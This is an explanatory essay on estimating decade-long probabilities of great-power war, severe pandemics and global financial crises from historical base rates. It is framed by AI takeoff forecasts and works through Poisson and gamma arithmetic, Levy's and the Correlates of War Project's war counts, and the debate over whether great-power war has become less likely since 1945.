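# Base rates of great-power war, pandemics and financial crises over a decade

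## What counts as a major shock, and how does a count of past events become a probability?

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, which forecasters use as a starting estimate for the future. Insurers use base rates for floods and car accidents, where they have thousands of cases to count. Wars between the strongest states, severe pandemics and worldwide financial crises are harder to estimate this way because each has happened only a handful of times since good records began, and historians disagree about which events qualify. To estimate the probability of such an event in the next ten years, forecasters have to decide what to count, then turn a very small count into a probability without claiming more precision than the cases allow.

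People who forecast artificial intelligence have a particular reason to want the probability of a major shock over a decade, because several of the best-known forecasts describe how fast AI could advance without interruption, and a war, pandemic or financial crash could interrupt it. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching people at most valuable work to far exceeding them. Most accounts attribute it to a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Chan and colleagues, whose feedback model is the starting point of *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), use the term intelligence explosion for the extreme case, in which years of advances happen within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a slow takeoff as one in which progress stays continuous and outsiders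 can observe it.

### How long a takeoff might last

In November 2026, the forecasts of fast AI progress became even faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had sent four researchers into the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can hardly judge this claim because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

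It still changed forecasters' estimates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. METR's forecast from February 2026 is stated in its title, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks that overstate what AI does in real work. AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after his own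 adjustment, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores had implied task lengths 30 to 40 times greater.

Those dates are for the start of a takeoff, and estimates of its length vary at least as much. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 60% chance that fewer than three years would separate the full automation of coding from superintelligence. Halstead wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that takeoffs of five years or more become "quite unlikely" once one allows for AI speeding up hardware research. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for a question by casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, was 32.6 months in late 2025, and a related question had a range of 5 to 159 months.

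Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* makes a careful case for the slower end. It estimates how long it will take to get from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, giving a 25% chance of less than a year, 50% of less than four and 75% of less than ten. It puts the median time from the same starting point to an AI that could deliver a century's worth of technology in a single year at ten years. In the essay's most likely single path, AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs arrives in 2031, superintelligence follows in the late 2030s, and explosive economic growth comes between then and the early 2040s.

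A takeoff window of five to fifteen years therefore fits the slower half of current forecasts. It also fits a path like that last one, measured from now to its end. A window of one to three years fits the November forecasts better. The formulas below work for any length.

### Which events are large enough

AI development has some bottlenecks where an outside event could hurt it. According to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. Focus Taiwan reported in September 2026 that TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market had reached a record 72.5%, and that demand for AI servers had filled its 3- and 5-nanometre production processes, leaving little spare capacity. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as limits that could slow growth. A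 war could disrupt chip production, a financial crisis could reduce investment, and a pandemic could affect the workforce.

A major shock is an event at least as disruptive as a direct great-power war, COVID-19 or the 2008 financial crisis. Great powers are the few states that a given dataset lists as having the largest military reach of their time. A great-power war has at least one of them on each side, so the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 does not qualify. A financial crisis counts only if it is global, striking several of the largest economies at about the same time. This is a much higher bar than a systemic banking crisis, in which much of one country's banking system fails or the state has to rescue it.

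Defining a major shock by general disruption is a compromise. A blockade that stopped chip exports from Taiwan without fighting between great powers might delay AI more than a recession on the scale of 2008. But a definition based on effects on AI would have no historical record behind it, whereas records of wars, epidemics and banking panics go back centuries.

The estimated probability of a major pandemic depends heavily on how many deaths an event must cause to count. If every influenza or coronavirus pandemic counts, there have been at least five since 1900 (1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020), or about 4% a year. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people on official counts and several times that on estimates that include unreported deaths, which is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.4% of the world's population. If a pandemic must have killed at least as large a share of the population as COVID-19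 did, the 2009 influenza no longer counts, and on most estimates neither do those of 1957 and 1968. The remaining two events give a rate of 1.6% a year. If a pandemic must have killed more than 3% of humanity, COVID-19 doesn't count either. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, found three pandemics that deadly in Wikipedia's list of epidemics, the earliest being the Antonine Plague of the second century. That is roughly one every 600 years, or 0.16% a year.

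The annual rate therefore falls by a factor of 25 between the loosest threshold and the strictest, even though no facts are in dispute. The type of threshold also matters. HIV has killed about 40 million people, far more than the official toll of COVID-19, but it did so over four decades and never caused a sudden worldwide shutdown of offices and factories. It would count as a major shock under a definition based on deaths alone, but not under one based on disruption.

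### From an annual rate to a window probability

Suppose an event has a chance p of happening in any one year, and that what happens in one year has no influence on the next. The chance that a year passes without the event is 1 − p. Chances of independent outcomes multiply, so the chance that n years in a row pass without it is (1 − p)^n. Everything else is the window probability, the chance of at least one event within the stated number of years:

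window probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of it not happening in ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 0.817, so the chance of at least one event is 18.3%. Adding up the ten yearly chances gives 20%, which is too high because it counts decades with two events twice.

A year is an arbitrary unit, though, and wars do not wait for January. Let r be the expected number of events per year, and cut each year into k thin slices, each with a chance r/k of containing an event. The chance that t years pass quietly is then (1 − r/k)^(kt). As the slices get thinner this expression settles on e^(−rt), where e is the constant 2.718..., and so:

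window probability = 1 − e^(−rt)

This is the formula for a Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. It gives these values:

| Annual rate | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 2% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| 4% | 18.1% | 33.0% | 45.1% |

The year-by-year formula gives nearly the same numbers. The largest difference is in the bottom right corner, where its result is 0.7 percentage points higher. Multiplying the rate by the number of years is accurate enough for low rates and short windows, but it overstates the probability for high rates over long windows. For example, 4% times 15 years gives 60%, while the formulas give about 45%.

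The formula gives a ten-year probability of about 33% for any pandemic, 15% for one at least as deadly as COVID-19 and 1.6% for one that kills more than 3% of humanity. A shorter window lowers the probability. At 2% a year, the chance of an interruption is 5.8% if the whole takeoff lasts three years and 2% if it lasts one. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff can reasonably give shocks little weight, unless the rate is much higher than history suggests.

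### Three events in 150 years

Nobody knows the true annual rate, although the table treats it as known. If a 150-year record contained three events, the obvious estimate would be three divided by 150, or 2% a year, which the table converts to an 18% chance of at least one event over ten years.

Three events in 150 years could have come from quite different underlying rates. At a rate of 1% a year, the expected number is 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 19%. At 4% a year, the expected number is six, and the chance of three or fewer is 15%. The record is therefore consistent with both rates, although they imply ten-year probabilities of 9.5% and 33%.

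A gamma distribution can represent this uncertainty. It is a curve over all the positive values a rate could take, defined by a shape, which acts here like a count of events, and a length of observation in years. Its mean is the shape divided by the length. Sevilla and Erdil derive it by first giving each possible rate λ a weight proportional to 1/λ, before looking at any record. They use this weighting because it is the only one that stays the same whether time is measured in days, years or centuries. The probability of seeing S events in T years is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(S−1) e^(−λT), which is the gamma distribution with shape S and length T. Averaging the chance of no events in t years over this distribution gives (1 + t/T)^(−S).

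There is a wrinkle. Where the analyst fixed the length of the record beforehand, Sevilla and Erdil recommend S + 1 in place of S, as if the record held one extra "virtual" event. Their reason is consistency with the case of zero events, where the plain version breaks down. They admit that the addition makes forecasts run high. For the invented case the two versions come out like this:

| Gamma distribution for the rate | Mean rate | 90% interval for the rate | Ten-year probability, averaged over the curve | Ten-year range |
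|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 3, 150 years | 2.0% | 0.5% to 4.2% | 17.6% | 5% to 34% |
| Shape 4, 150 years (one virtual event) | 2.7% | 0.9% to 5.2% | 22.8% | 9% to 40% |

The averaged probabilities, 18% and 23%, differ by about five points because of a choice that we cannot settle from the data, but this gap is small compared with the ranges in the last column. From three events in 150 years, we can estimate a probability of around 20% a decade, though 7% or 35% would not be very surprising. The 18.1% in the first table is more precise than the data justify.

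Small counts are also sensitive to how borderline cases are classified. If reclassifying one case changes the count from three events to two or four, the simple ten-year estimate becomes 12% or 23%. Disagreements over one or two cases are normal for wars and pandemics.

### No events at all

When no event of a given kind has been recorded, we still need to estimate how small its probability is. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) opens with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which one speaker declared a set of gas pipeline joints absolutely safe because no one had ever reported a failure at the site. An opponent answered, correctly, that the risk could be very small but never zero.

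If the true rate of an event were 4% a year, the probability of 80 years without one would be only 4%, so such a record is strong evidence against a rate that high. The probability would be 20% at a rate of 2% a year, about 45% at 1%, and about 67% at 0.5%. A record with no events therefore puts a ceiling on the rate but gives little information about where below the ceiling the rate lies. The usual ceiling, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of years, here about 3.7%.

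A single best estimate is harder to get. The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil found a flaw in it: the answer depends on how the record is divided into trials. In their example, a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil use this limit as their formula for a record with no events, so after T quiet years the chance of t more is 1/(1 + t/T). After 80 quiet years, the chance of an event in the next ten is 11%.

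That 11% comes more from an assumption than from evidence, because the formula adds one virtual event to a record that contains no real ones. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the original rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events, since it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. Sevilla and Erdil concede that their own version is also a poor guide where there is good reason to expect a long wait. It is safest to treat 11% as a cautious figure and consider it alongside what older history or an understanding of causes suggests.

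An analyst can also get a count of zero by starting the period the day after the last event. The opposite mistake is to start the period on the day of the first known event and count that event, even though the choice of starting date guaranteed its inclusion. In the example of pandemics that killed over 3% of humanity, Sevilla and Erdil leave out the Antonine Plague for this reason and then add one virtual event, so the count happens to stay at three.

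### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these formulas assume that the annual rate in the past record still applies today. The gamma interval accounts only for chance variation under a constant rate. Nuclear weapons, vaccines or central banks may have changed the rate, and AI may change it again, in which case the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

The formulas also assume that events are independent, but real events often cluster. If ten events in 500 years were scattered at random, the annual rate would be 2% and the chance of at least one in a decade would be 18%. If they always came in close pairs, there would be only five pairs, and the chance of a new pair beginning in a given decade would be about 9.5%. Just after the first event of a pair, though, a second would be nearly certain. If wars, pandemics and financial crises were independent of one another, their annual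 rates could be added and used in the same formula, so three rates of 1% would give a combined rate of 3% and a 26% chance of at least one event over ten years. This calculation doesn't hold if they are linked.

A third assumption is that the record is complete. For most of history nobody registered deaths across whole continents, and an epidemic that no chronicler described is missing from every list. These early gaps lower the estimated rate, especially for events near the threshold, which were easiest to overlook.

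Longer records would help with small numbers if the older cases were comparable. Twelve events in 600 years would narrow the 90% interval in the invented case to between 1.2% and 3.0% a year, but a record that long reaches back to the Hundred Years' War. Sevilla and Erdil's example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile shows how much the choice of record can matter even in the easiest setting. They estimated the chance of another one between 2022 and 2030 at 52% from the latest earthquake alone, 62% from the last three and 56% from the last fourteen, going back to 1906. The longest record is probably the best there, because the geology has hardly changed in a century. We can't assume the same of armies, hospitals or banks, so no formula can replace historical judgement in choosing the comparison class, the set of past cases similar enough to the future one to teach us something about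 it.

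## How often have great powers fought each other, and why do the counts differ?

The political scientist Jack Levy counted 64 great-power wars between 1495 and 1975. Data from the Correlates of War Project, which began cataloguing wars in the 1960s, yield ten since 1816. If past frequencies held, the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years would be 74% based on Levy's count and about 38% based on the other. The counts differ because researchers make different choices about when to start counting, how many people must die, which states are great powers, and where one war ends and another begins. Historians mostly agree on what happened in these wars.

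### Levy's list, from 1495

Levy (1983), in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, extended the Correlates of War Project's approach, developed for wars after 1815, back to 1495. According to the archive description of Levy (1994), *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, a great power plays a major role in international security, has high military capability compared with other states, can project force beyond its borders, and is recognized by other states as a great power. Under the same rules, a war must average at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, to exclude long conflicts with little fighting.

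In *Data Analysis 3*, Goldstein reprints and sorts the whole list of 119 wars in which at least one great power fought. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of these wars, and in the other 55 they fought only weaker opponents.

General wars, which draw in most of the great powers, are much rarer. In *Theories of General War*, Levy counts a war as general only if at least half of the great powers take part, battle deaths exceed 1,000 per million Europeans, and victory for one side could plausibly make it the leading power or topple the existing one. Of the 64 great-power wars, 22 meet the battle-death threshold and ten meet all three criteria, including the Thirty Years' War, the Seven Years' War and both world wars. This fits Levy's looser statement in *War and Peace* (2017) that general wars have occurred at least once or twice a century since 1500.

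### The lists that start in 1816

The Correlates of War project lists 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. Its codebook, *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees, 2023), requires a war to involve sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle deaths among combatants within twelve months. Both sides must be capable of effective resistance, which excludes massacres. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or loses 100 people in battle.

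The project has its own list of great powers, which it calls major powers. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) uses this list and counts ten wars with a major power on each side: the Crimean War, the French war against Austria in Italy in 1859, the Austro-Prussian and Franco-Prussian wars, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, two border battles between Soviet and Japanese troops at Changkufeng (1938) and Nomonhan (1939), the two world wars, and the Korean War.

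The two lists differ in their dates. An open entry in the middle column means the state was still a great power when Levy's list ended in 1975.

| State | Levy, from 1495 | Correlates of War, from 1816 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1495– | 1816–1940, 1945– |
| England/Britain | 1495– | 1816– |
| Austria | 1495–1519, 1556–1918 | 1816–1918 |
| Spain | 1495–1519, 1556–1808 | not listed |
| Austria and Spain under one Habsburg ruler | 1519–1556 | before the period |
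| Ottoman Empire | 1495–1699 | not listed |
| Netherlands | 1609–1713 | not listed |
| Sweden | 1617–1721 | not listed |
| Russia/Soviet Union | 1721– | 1816–1917, 1922– |
| Prussia/Germany | 1740– | 1816–1918, 1925–1945, 1991– |
| Italy | 1861–1943 | 1860–1943 |
| United States | 1898– | 1898– |
| Japan | 1905–1945 | 1895–1945, 1991– |
| China | 1949– | 1950– |

The Interstate War Data revise the Correlates of War list, so they are not an independent source. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A deeper look at interstate war data*, kept the project's rules, corrected its coding, added wars and participants it had missed, and extended coverage to 2013. They also compiled the first systematic list of interstate wars since 1816 with at least 500 battle deaths. Their data follow the project's rules, so a count of great-power wars from them would naturally use the project's roster of great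 powers too.

### The rates

The annual rate is the number of wars divided by the number of years, and the Poisson formula converts it into a ten-year probability. By either roster, no war since 1953 has had great powers on both sides (Ukraine is on neither roster), so the rows that begin in 1816 or later run to the end of 2025.

| What counts | List | Wars | Period | Annual rate | Ten-year probability |
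|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great power on at least one side | Levy | 119 | 1495–1975 | 24.7% | 92% |
| Great powers on both sides | Levy | 64 | 1495–1975 | 13.3% | 74% |
| Both sides, over 1,000 deaths per million Europeans | Levy | 22 | 1495–1975 | 4.6% | 37% |
| General wars | Levy | 10 | 1495–1975 | 2.1% | 19% |
| Great powers on both sides | Siverson and Ward | 10 | 1816–2025 | 4.8% | 38% |
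| Great powers on both sides | Levy | 9 | 1816–2025 | 4.3% | 35% |
| Both sides, over 100,000 great-power battle deaths | Levy | 5 | 1816–2025 | 2.4% | 21% |
| World wars only | both | 2 | 1816–2025 | 1.0% | 9% |
| Great powers on both sides, Korea included | both | 1 | 1946–2025 | 1.3% | 12% |

"Wars involving great powers" is a poor category for forecasting a major shock because such wars are almost a normal part of international politics, with a rate of 25% a year (first row). The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and neither war stopped the growth of AI.

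### The start date

The start date affects the rate more than any other choice except how large a war must be to count. Of the 64 great-power wars on Levy's list, 27 began between 1495 and 1599, 17 in the seventeenth century, ten in the eighteenth, five in the nineteenth and five between 1900 and 1975. The rate through 2025 is 12.1% a year when counted from 1495, 8.7% from 1600, 6.1% from 1700, 4.3% from 1816 and 4.0% from 1900. Moving the start from 1495 to 1900 lowers the ten-year probability of a new war from 70% to 33%.

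By Goldstein's count, which includes wars against the Ottoman Empire, great powers fought each other in all but three years between 1511 and 1606. But many of those wars were small and fought between dynasties. His list includes Arundel's Rebellion of 1549–50 as a war between England and France, with about 6,000 dead. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), a working paper that applies modern statistical tests to western Europe alone, supports a sustained fall in the frequency of great-power wars beginning well before 1945, but treats it as a regional change, not a global one. An average over five centuries therefore mixes periods with very different rates, and the sixteenth century, the period least like ours, contributes the largest share of the wars.

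Starting in 1816, the year after the Napoleonic Wars ended, also biases the rate downward, because the count begins in a lull and omits the two great wars that preceded it. Moving the start back to 1792, when the French Revolutionary Wars broke out, raises Levy's count from nine wars in 210 years to eleven in 234. The annual rate rises only from 4.3% to 4.7%, so the bias is small.

*On (the Likelihood of) War* (Coulson 2022) shows the same sensitivity for conflicts of every kind, using Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalogue, which has 3,708 conflicts between 1400 and 2000. The average number starting each year ranged from 3.5 in the eighteenth century to 8.2 in the nineteenth. Shifting the hundred-year blocks by fifty years raised the highest average to 8.8, for 1850 to 1950. Depending on how the catalogue is divided, conflict can appear to be rising or falling.

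### The death threshold

Levy's figures for great powers' own battle deaths allow wars to be counted at different thresholds. Of the 64 great-power wars since 1495, 53 killed at least 10,000 great-power soldiers, 19 killed at least 100,000, and five killed over a million. Over the period to 1975, those counts give rates of 11.0%, 4.0% and 1.0% a year, or ten-year probabilities of 67%, 33% and 10%. The Seven Years' War, at 992,000 deaths, and the Korean War, at 955,000, fall just short of a million. Nobody knows the death toll of an eighteenth-century war to within 1%, so a small error in the estimate could change the count at that threshold.

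A threshold below 1,000 deaths could bring in conflicts such as the 1969 border clashes between Soviet and Chinese troops, which killed fewer than 1,000 people by most estimates. Counting them would add a second great-power war after 1945, between two nuclear-armed states. The 500-death list by Reiter and colleagues could include such cases, depending on which death estimate one accepts.

The 1,000-death threshold is also less firm than it looks. According to the Correlates of War Project's paper on types of war, earlier editions of its data required 1,000 deaths among all the states in a war, while the current rule requires them within twelve months. The documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_war_inter*, a version of the data for statistical software, notes ten cases in which deaths total exactly 1,000 or 1,001. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and more likely someone judged these conflicts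 to be wars and entered the smallest number that qualified.

### Who is a great power

Leaving the Ottoman Empire out of Levy's list of great powers would remove 15 of his 64 great-power wars and lower the rate to 1975 from 13.3% to 10.2%. He defends including it, since Ottoman armies fought the Habsburgs repeatedly on a scale that few European wars of the time matched. He counts the Netherlands as a great power only from 1609, the year it signed a truce with Spain, so he doesn't count the Dutch war of independence before the truce as a great-power war.

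After 1816 the two rosters give almost the same number of wars, and eight wars appear on both lists. The Correlates of War roster counts Japan as a great power from 1895, after it defeated China, and so includes the Russo-Japanese War. Levy counts Japan only from 1905, after it defeated Russia, and so excludes that war. He keeps Russia on his roster through its revolution and counts the foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War, while the Correlates of War Project suspends Russia from 1917 to 1922. Siverson and Ward include Changkufeng, which Levy omits. The ten-year probability of a great-power war is 32% if we count only the eight shared wars and 41% if we count all eleven that appear on either list.

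The choice of roster determines which future wars would count as great-power wars. The Correlates of War roster has included Germany and Japan again since 1991, so it would count a war between China and Japan. India is on neither roster, so a large war between China and India would not count, although both have nuclear weapons and over a billion people. The file in peacesciencer's *Correlates of War Major Powers Data (1816-2016)* (2025) has 14 periods of major-power status, as many as Siverson and Ward listed in 2002, so the project seems to have added no major powers in between.

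A longer list of great powers also contains more pairs of states that could fight. Siverson and Ward count six pairs in 1947, ten once China joined and 21 after 1991. The number of pairs is a poor measure of risk unless one also considers which pairs are rivals. Assigning every pair the same risk would imply that the danger more than tripled between 1947 and 1991, even though ten of the 21 pairs are among the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which all belong to the same system of alliances.

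### The Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and an American-led United Nations force that included British and French troops came to the South's defence. Great powers fought on only one side until October, when Chinese troops entered the war. They pushed the American-led force back down the peninsula and fought until the armistice of July 1953. By Levy's figures, the great powers lost 955,000 soldiers, more than in any other war since Napoleon except the two world wars.

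Whether great powers have fought each other since 1945 therefore depends on whether China was a great power when it entered the Korean War in October 1950. Both lists count it as one by then, Levy's from 1949 and the Correlates of War Project's from 1950. But J. David Singer, who founded the project, questioned whether China had really become a major power before the war. According to Siverson and Ward, he avoided the problem by limiting his analysis of the post-war peace to a "central system" that left China out. He and Melvin Small had earlier written that separating this central system from the rest made sense only up to the First World War.

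There is still a reasonable case for Singer's doubt. The Communist government was a year old and had just won a civil war. Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, and Levy's own definition of a great power includes taking a large role in international organisations. Levy also seems to treat Japan and China inconsistently. He counts Japan as a great power only after it had defeated one, so he leaves out the war in which it did so. If he had applied the same rule to China, it would have become a great power in 1953, and the Korean War would not be on his list.

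But counting the Korean War is more defensible than leaving it out. China could prove its strength by fighting only because it already had an army able to stop the strongest state in the world and hold it for nearly three years. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American ones, and about 300 Soviets died, according to Russian figures. The Correlates of War counts a state as a participant if it loses 100 people in battle, so a strict coder could list the Soviet Union as a combatant. There would then be great powers on both sides whatever China's status was.

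Counting the Korean War as a great-power war nearly doubles a forecast based only on the nuclear age, but changes one based on the record since 1816 much less. In the record since 1816, removing Korea from the ten wars lowers the annual rate from 4.8% to 4.3% and the ten-year probability from 38% to 35%. In the 80 years since 1945, there has been one war if Korea counts and none if it doesn't. For that period, Sevilla and Erdil's formula, which adds one virtual event to the record, gives a ten-year probability of 21% with Korea and 11% without it.

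The Korean War also affects measures of duration. Siverson and Ward count 99.2 months of fighting between pairs of major powers in 1947–2000, all of it in Korea, against 77.9 months in 1816–1913. They credit the United States and China with 37.1 months, the length of the entire war, but China entered in October 1950, so the true figure is about 33. The later total is still higher after this correction, although that depends on adding together the overlapping months of China's fighting with the United States, Britain and France.

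### One war or several

Levy splits the Thirty Years' War into four wars and separates the French Revolutionary Wars from the Napoleonic Wars. Counting each set as one war would only reduce his 64 great-power wars to 60 and the annual rate from 13.3% to 12.5%. He does merge each set in his count of general wars.

Merging wars matters much more when the count is small. In his theory of the world economy, Immanuel Wallerstein counts only three "world wars" since 1495, treating 1914–1945 as one of them. Counting three general wars instead of ten would cut the ten-year probability of one from 19% to 6%. Levy objects that theorists merge the two world wars without applying the same rule elsewhere. Nobody merges the Dutch war against Spain with the Thirty Years' War, although the gap between them was shorter than the gap between the world wars.

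According to Sarkees, the Correlates of War Project counts one war as ending and another as beginning when one or more of the parties doing most of the fighting change. For example, a civil war becomes an interstate war if a foreign state takes over most of the fighting from the rebels. This is clearer than judging each case without a rule, but coders still have to decide who was doing most of the fighting.

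To forecast the chance of at least one war in a decade, it makes sense to merge wars that belong to the same crisis, since a second outbreak doesn't change whether the decade had a war. Merging Changkufeng and Nomonhan into the Second World War would leave eight wars since 1816 and a ten-year probability of 32%. We can also count decades directly. At least one of Siverson and Ward's ten wars broke out in 68 of the 201 ten-year spans that began between 1816 and 2016. That is 34%, slightly below the 38% from the formula because the wars came close together. Without the Korean War, the count is 58 spans, or 29%.

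### Errors in the Correlates of War data, and changes of dataset

Reiter and colleagues criticize the Correlates of War data for a "high number of coding errors" and for imprecise treatment of wars with many participants. The project has since acted on some of this criticism. Its newer dataset of fighting between pairs of states, described in *COW War Data, 1816*, treats each pair of opponents in a many-sided war separately and draws on a systematic comparison with the data of Reiter, Stam and Horowitz. But the main interstate list still ends in 2007, so it omits the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Paul Poast took over the war data in July 2026, according to a notice beside the project's *COW Country Codes*.

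Another complaint is about which states the data include. Under the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), to count as a state before 1920, a country had to have over 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Afghanistan enters only on 8 August 1919, so three wars between Britain and Afghanistan don't count as interstate wars. Kristian Gleditsch's revised list, which uses broader criteria for statehood, has 136 interstate wars up to 2007, compared with the project's 95. The broader criteria don't change the number of great-power wars, because every great power already qualified as a state.

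Some findings about war depend on the choice of dataset more than others. Tests of whether wars have become smaller since 1945 give much the same results on Gleditsch's list and on the original. Lewis Fry Richardson's classic finding that wars break out at random, as in a Poisson process, is less robust. He had 59 conflicts from 1820 to 1929 within a certain range of deaths. For the same years and range, Coulson found 125 in Brecke's catalogue and rejected the Poisson model, mainly because a few years had more outbreaks than the model predicts. There are too few great-power wars for such a test to be very informative about them, but Coulson's result is a reason to trust the direct count of decades over the formula where the two differ.

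There are few counts to compare for the years before 1816. Goldstein relied on Levy for nearly everything and noted that no other such dataset existed. Any systematic mistake Levy made about the sixteenth century therefore carries over to all the work that uses his list.

### A range for forecasts of AI

The most suitable count for forecasting disruption to AI starts in 1816, includes only wars with great powers on both sides, and merges linked wars. Wars with a great power on only one side are too common and often too local. Counting only general wars is too restrictive, because a war between the United States and China could cut off the supply of advanced chips even if every other great power stayed out. A high death threshold is also too restrictive, since a naval war around Taiwan might kill far fewer people than the Franco-Prussian War and still close the factories that make the chips.

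The definition also includes some wars that would not be major shocks. The Korean War killed almost a million soldiers, but the fighting stayed on one peninsula and the American economy grew throughout. Nomonhan was a remote border battle that few people outside the two armies noticed.

If the past annual rate still applies, a defensible range for the chance of a great-power war is about 2% to 5% a year, or 17% to 38% over ten years. The low end counts only the four wars since 1816 that killed over 100,000 great-power soldiers on Levy's figures, excluding Korea, and the high end counts all ten of Siverson and Ward's wars. My best single estimate from the long record is 4% a year, or about one chance in three per decade, which is close to the result of counting decades directly. Chance creates more uncertainty than the coding disputes do. Nine wars in 210 years are compatible with rates from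 2.2% to 6.9% a year, using a 90% interval from the gamma distribution. These estimates give the years before 1945 the same weight as the years since, and if great-power war has become less likely in the nuclear age, even 2% may be too high.

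## Has great-power war become less likely since 1945?

If the rate of the past two centuries still applies, the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years is about one in three. Yet great powers have fought each other at most once since 1945, in Korea. The historian John Gaddis called this period the "long peace" in 1986, meaning only that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other.

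In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war, like other kinds of violence, has become rarer and less deadly. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019), as did the computer scientist Aaron Clauset in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Both think the long peace since 1945 could be luck, with no change in the underlying risk of war. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, point out that these critics accept that battle deaths have fallen since the Second World War. They disagree with Pinker about whether fewer deaths mean a lower risk.

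### Why a few enormous wars make change hard to see

War sizes have a heavy tail, so wars far larger than the typical one are rare but not negligible. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives figures for the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data. The median number of battle deaths was 8,000 and the mean was 334,000. The Second World War accounted for almost 17 million, more than half of the total.

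Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied war statistics in the 1940s, proposed that war sizes follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant greater than 1. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The share of wars with at least x deaths is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so each tenfold increase in x cuts the share by about 70%. If war sizes followed a bell curve, the share would quickly drop to almost nothing.

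When α is below 2, the distribution's average is infinite, so a sample's average doesn't converge as the sample grows. Clauset illustrates this with a country where people's heights follow a power law but have the same average as in the United States. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see thousands of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

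Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, use a dataset that lists 362 wars before the end of 1945. Two of them, or about 0.6%, were at least as large as the First World War. If each new war has a 0.6% chance of growing that large, the chance that 200 wars in a row stay smaller is 30%. The dataset lists 212 wars after 1945, none of them that large. A run like this would be fairly common even if that chance had not changed.

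### The case that nothing has changed

Clauset's test uses the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He counts the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the real starting dates and drew each war's size at random from the 95 actual sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, a stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars.

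He also asked how long the peace would have to last before luck became a poor explanation. If large wars continued at the slower post-war pace, the record would fall outside 95% of the simulated histories about 100 years after 2003. With no large wars anywhere after 2003, this would happen only a few decades sooner.

His 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated record. If large wars had continued at their 1823–1939 rate, about ten would have begun between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer would have been only about 5%. But this comparison exaggerates the change, because ten of the nineteen earlier wars began between 1914 and 1939, and any period that follows the worst on record will look like an improvement. The right figure is probably between 5% and 62%, so the post-war record is mildly surprising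 under a constant rate.

The post-war record also fits other hypotheses that Clauset did not test. Spagat and van Weezel suggest, for example, that wars with over 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945, and no war since then has come close to that size. They add that if 100 peaceful years would be strong evidence against the no-change view, 50 should already be some evidence against it.

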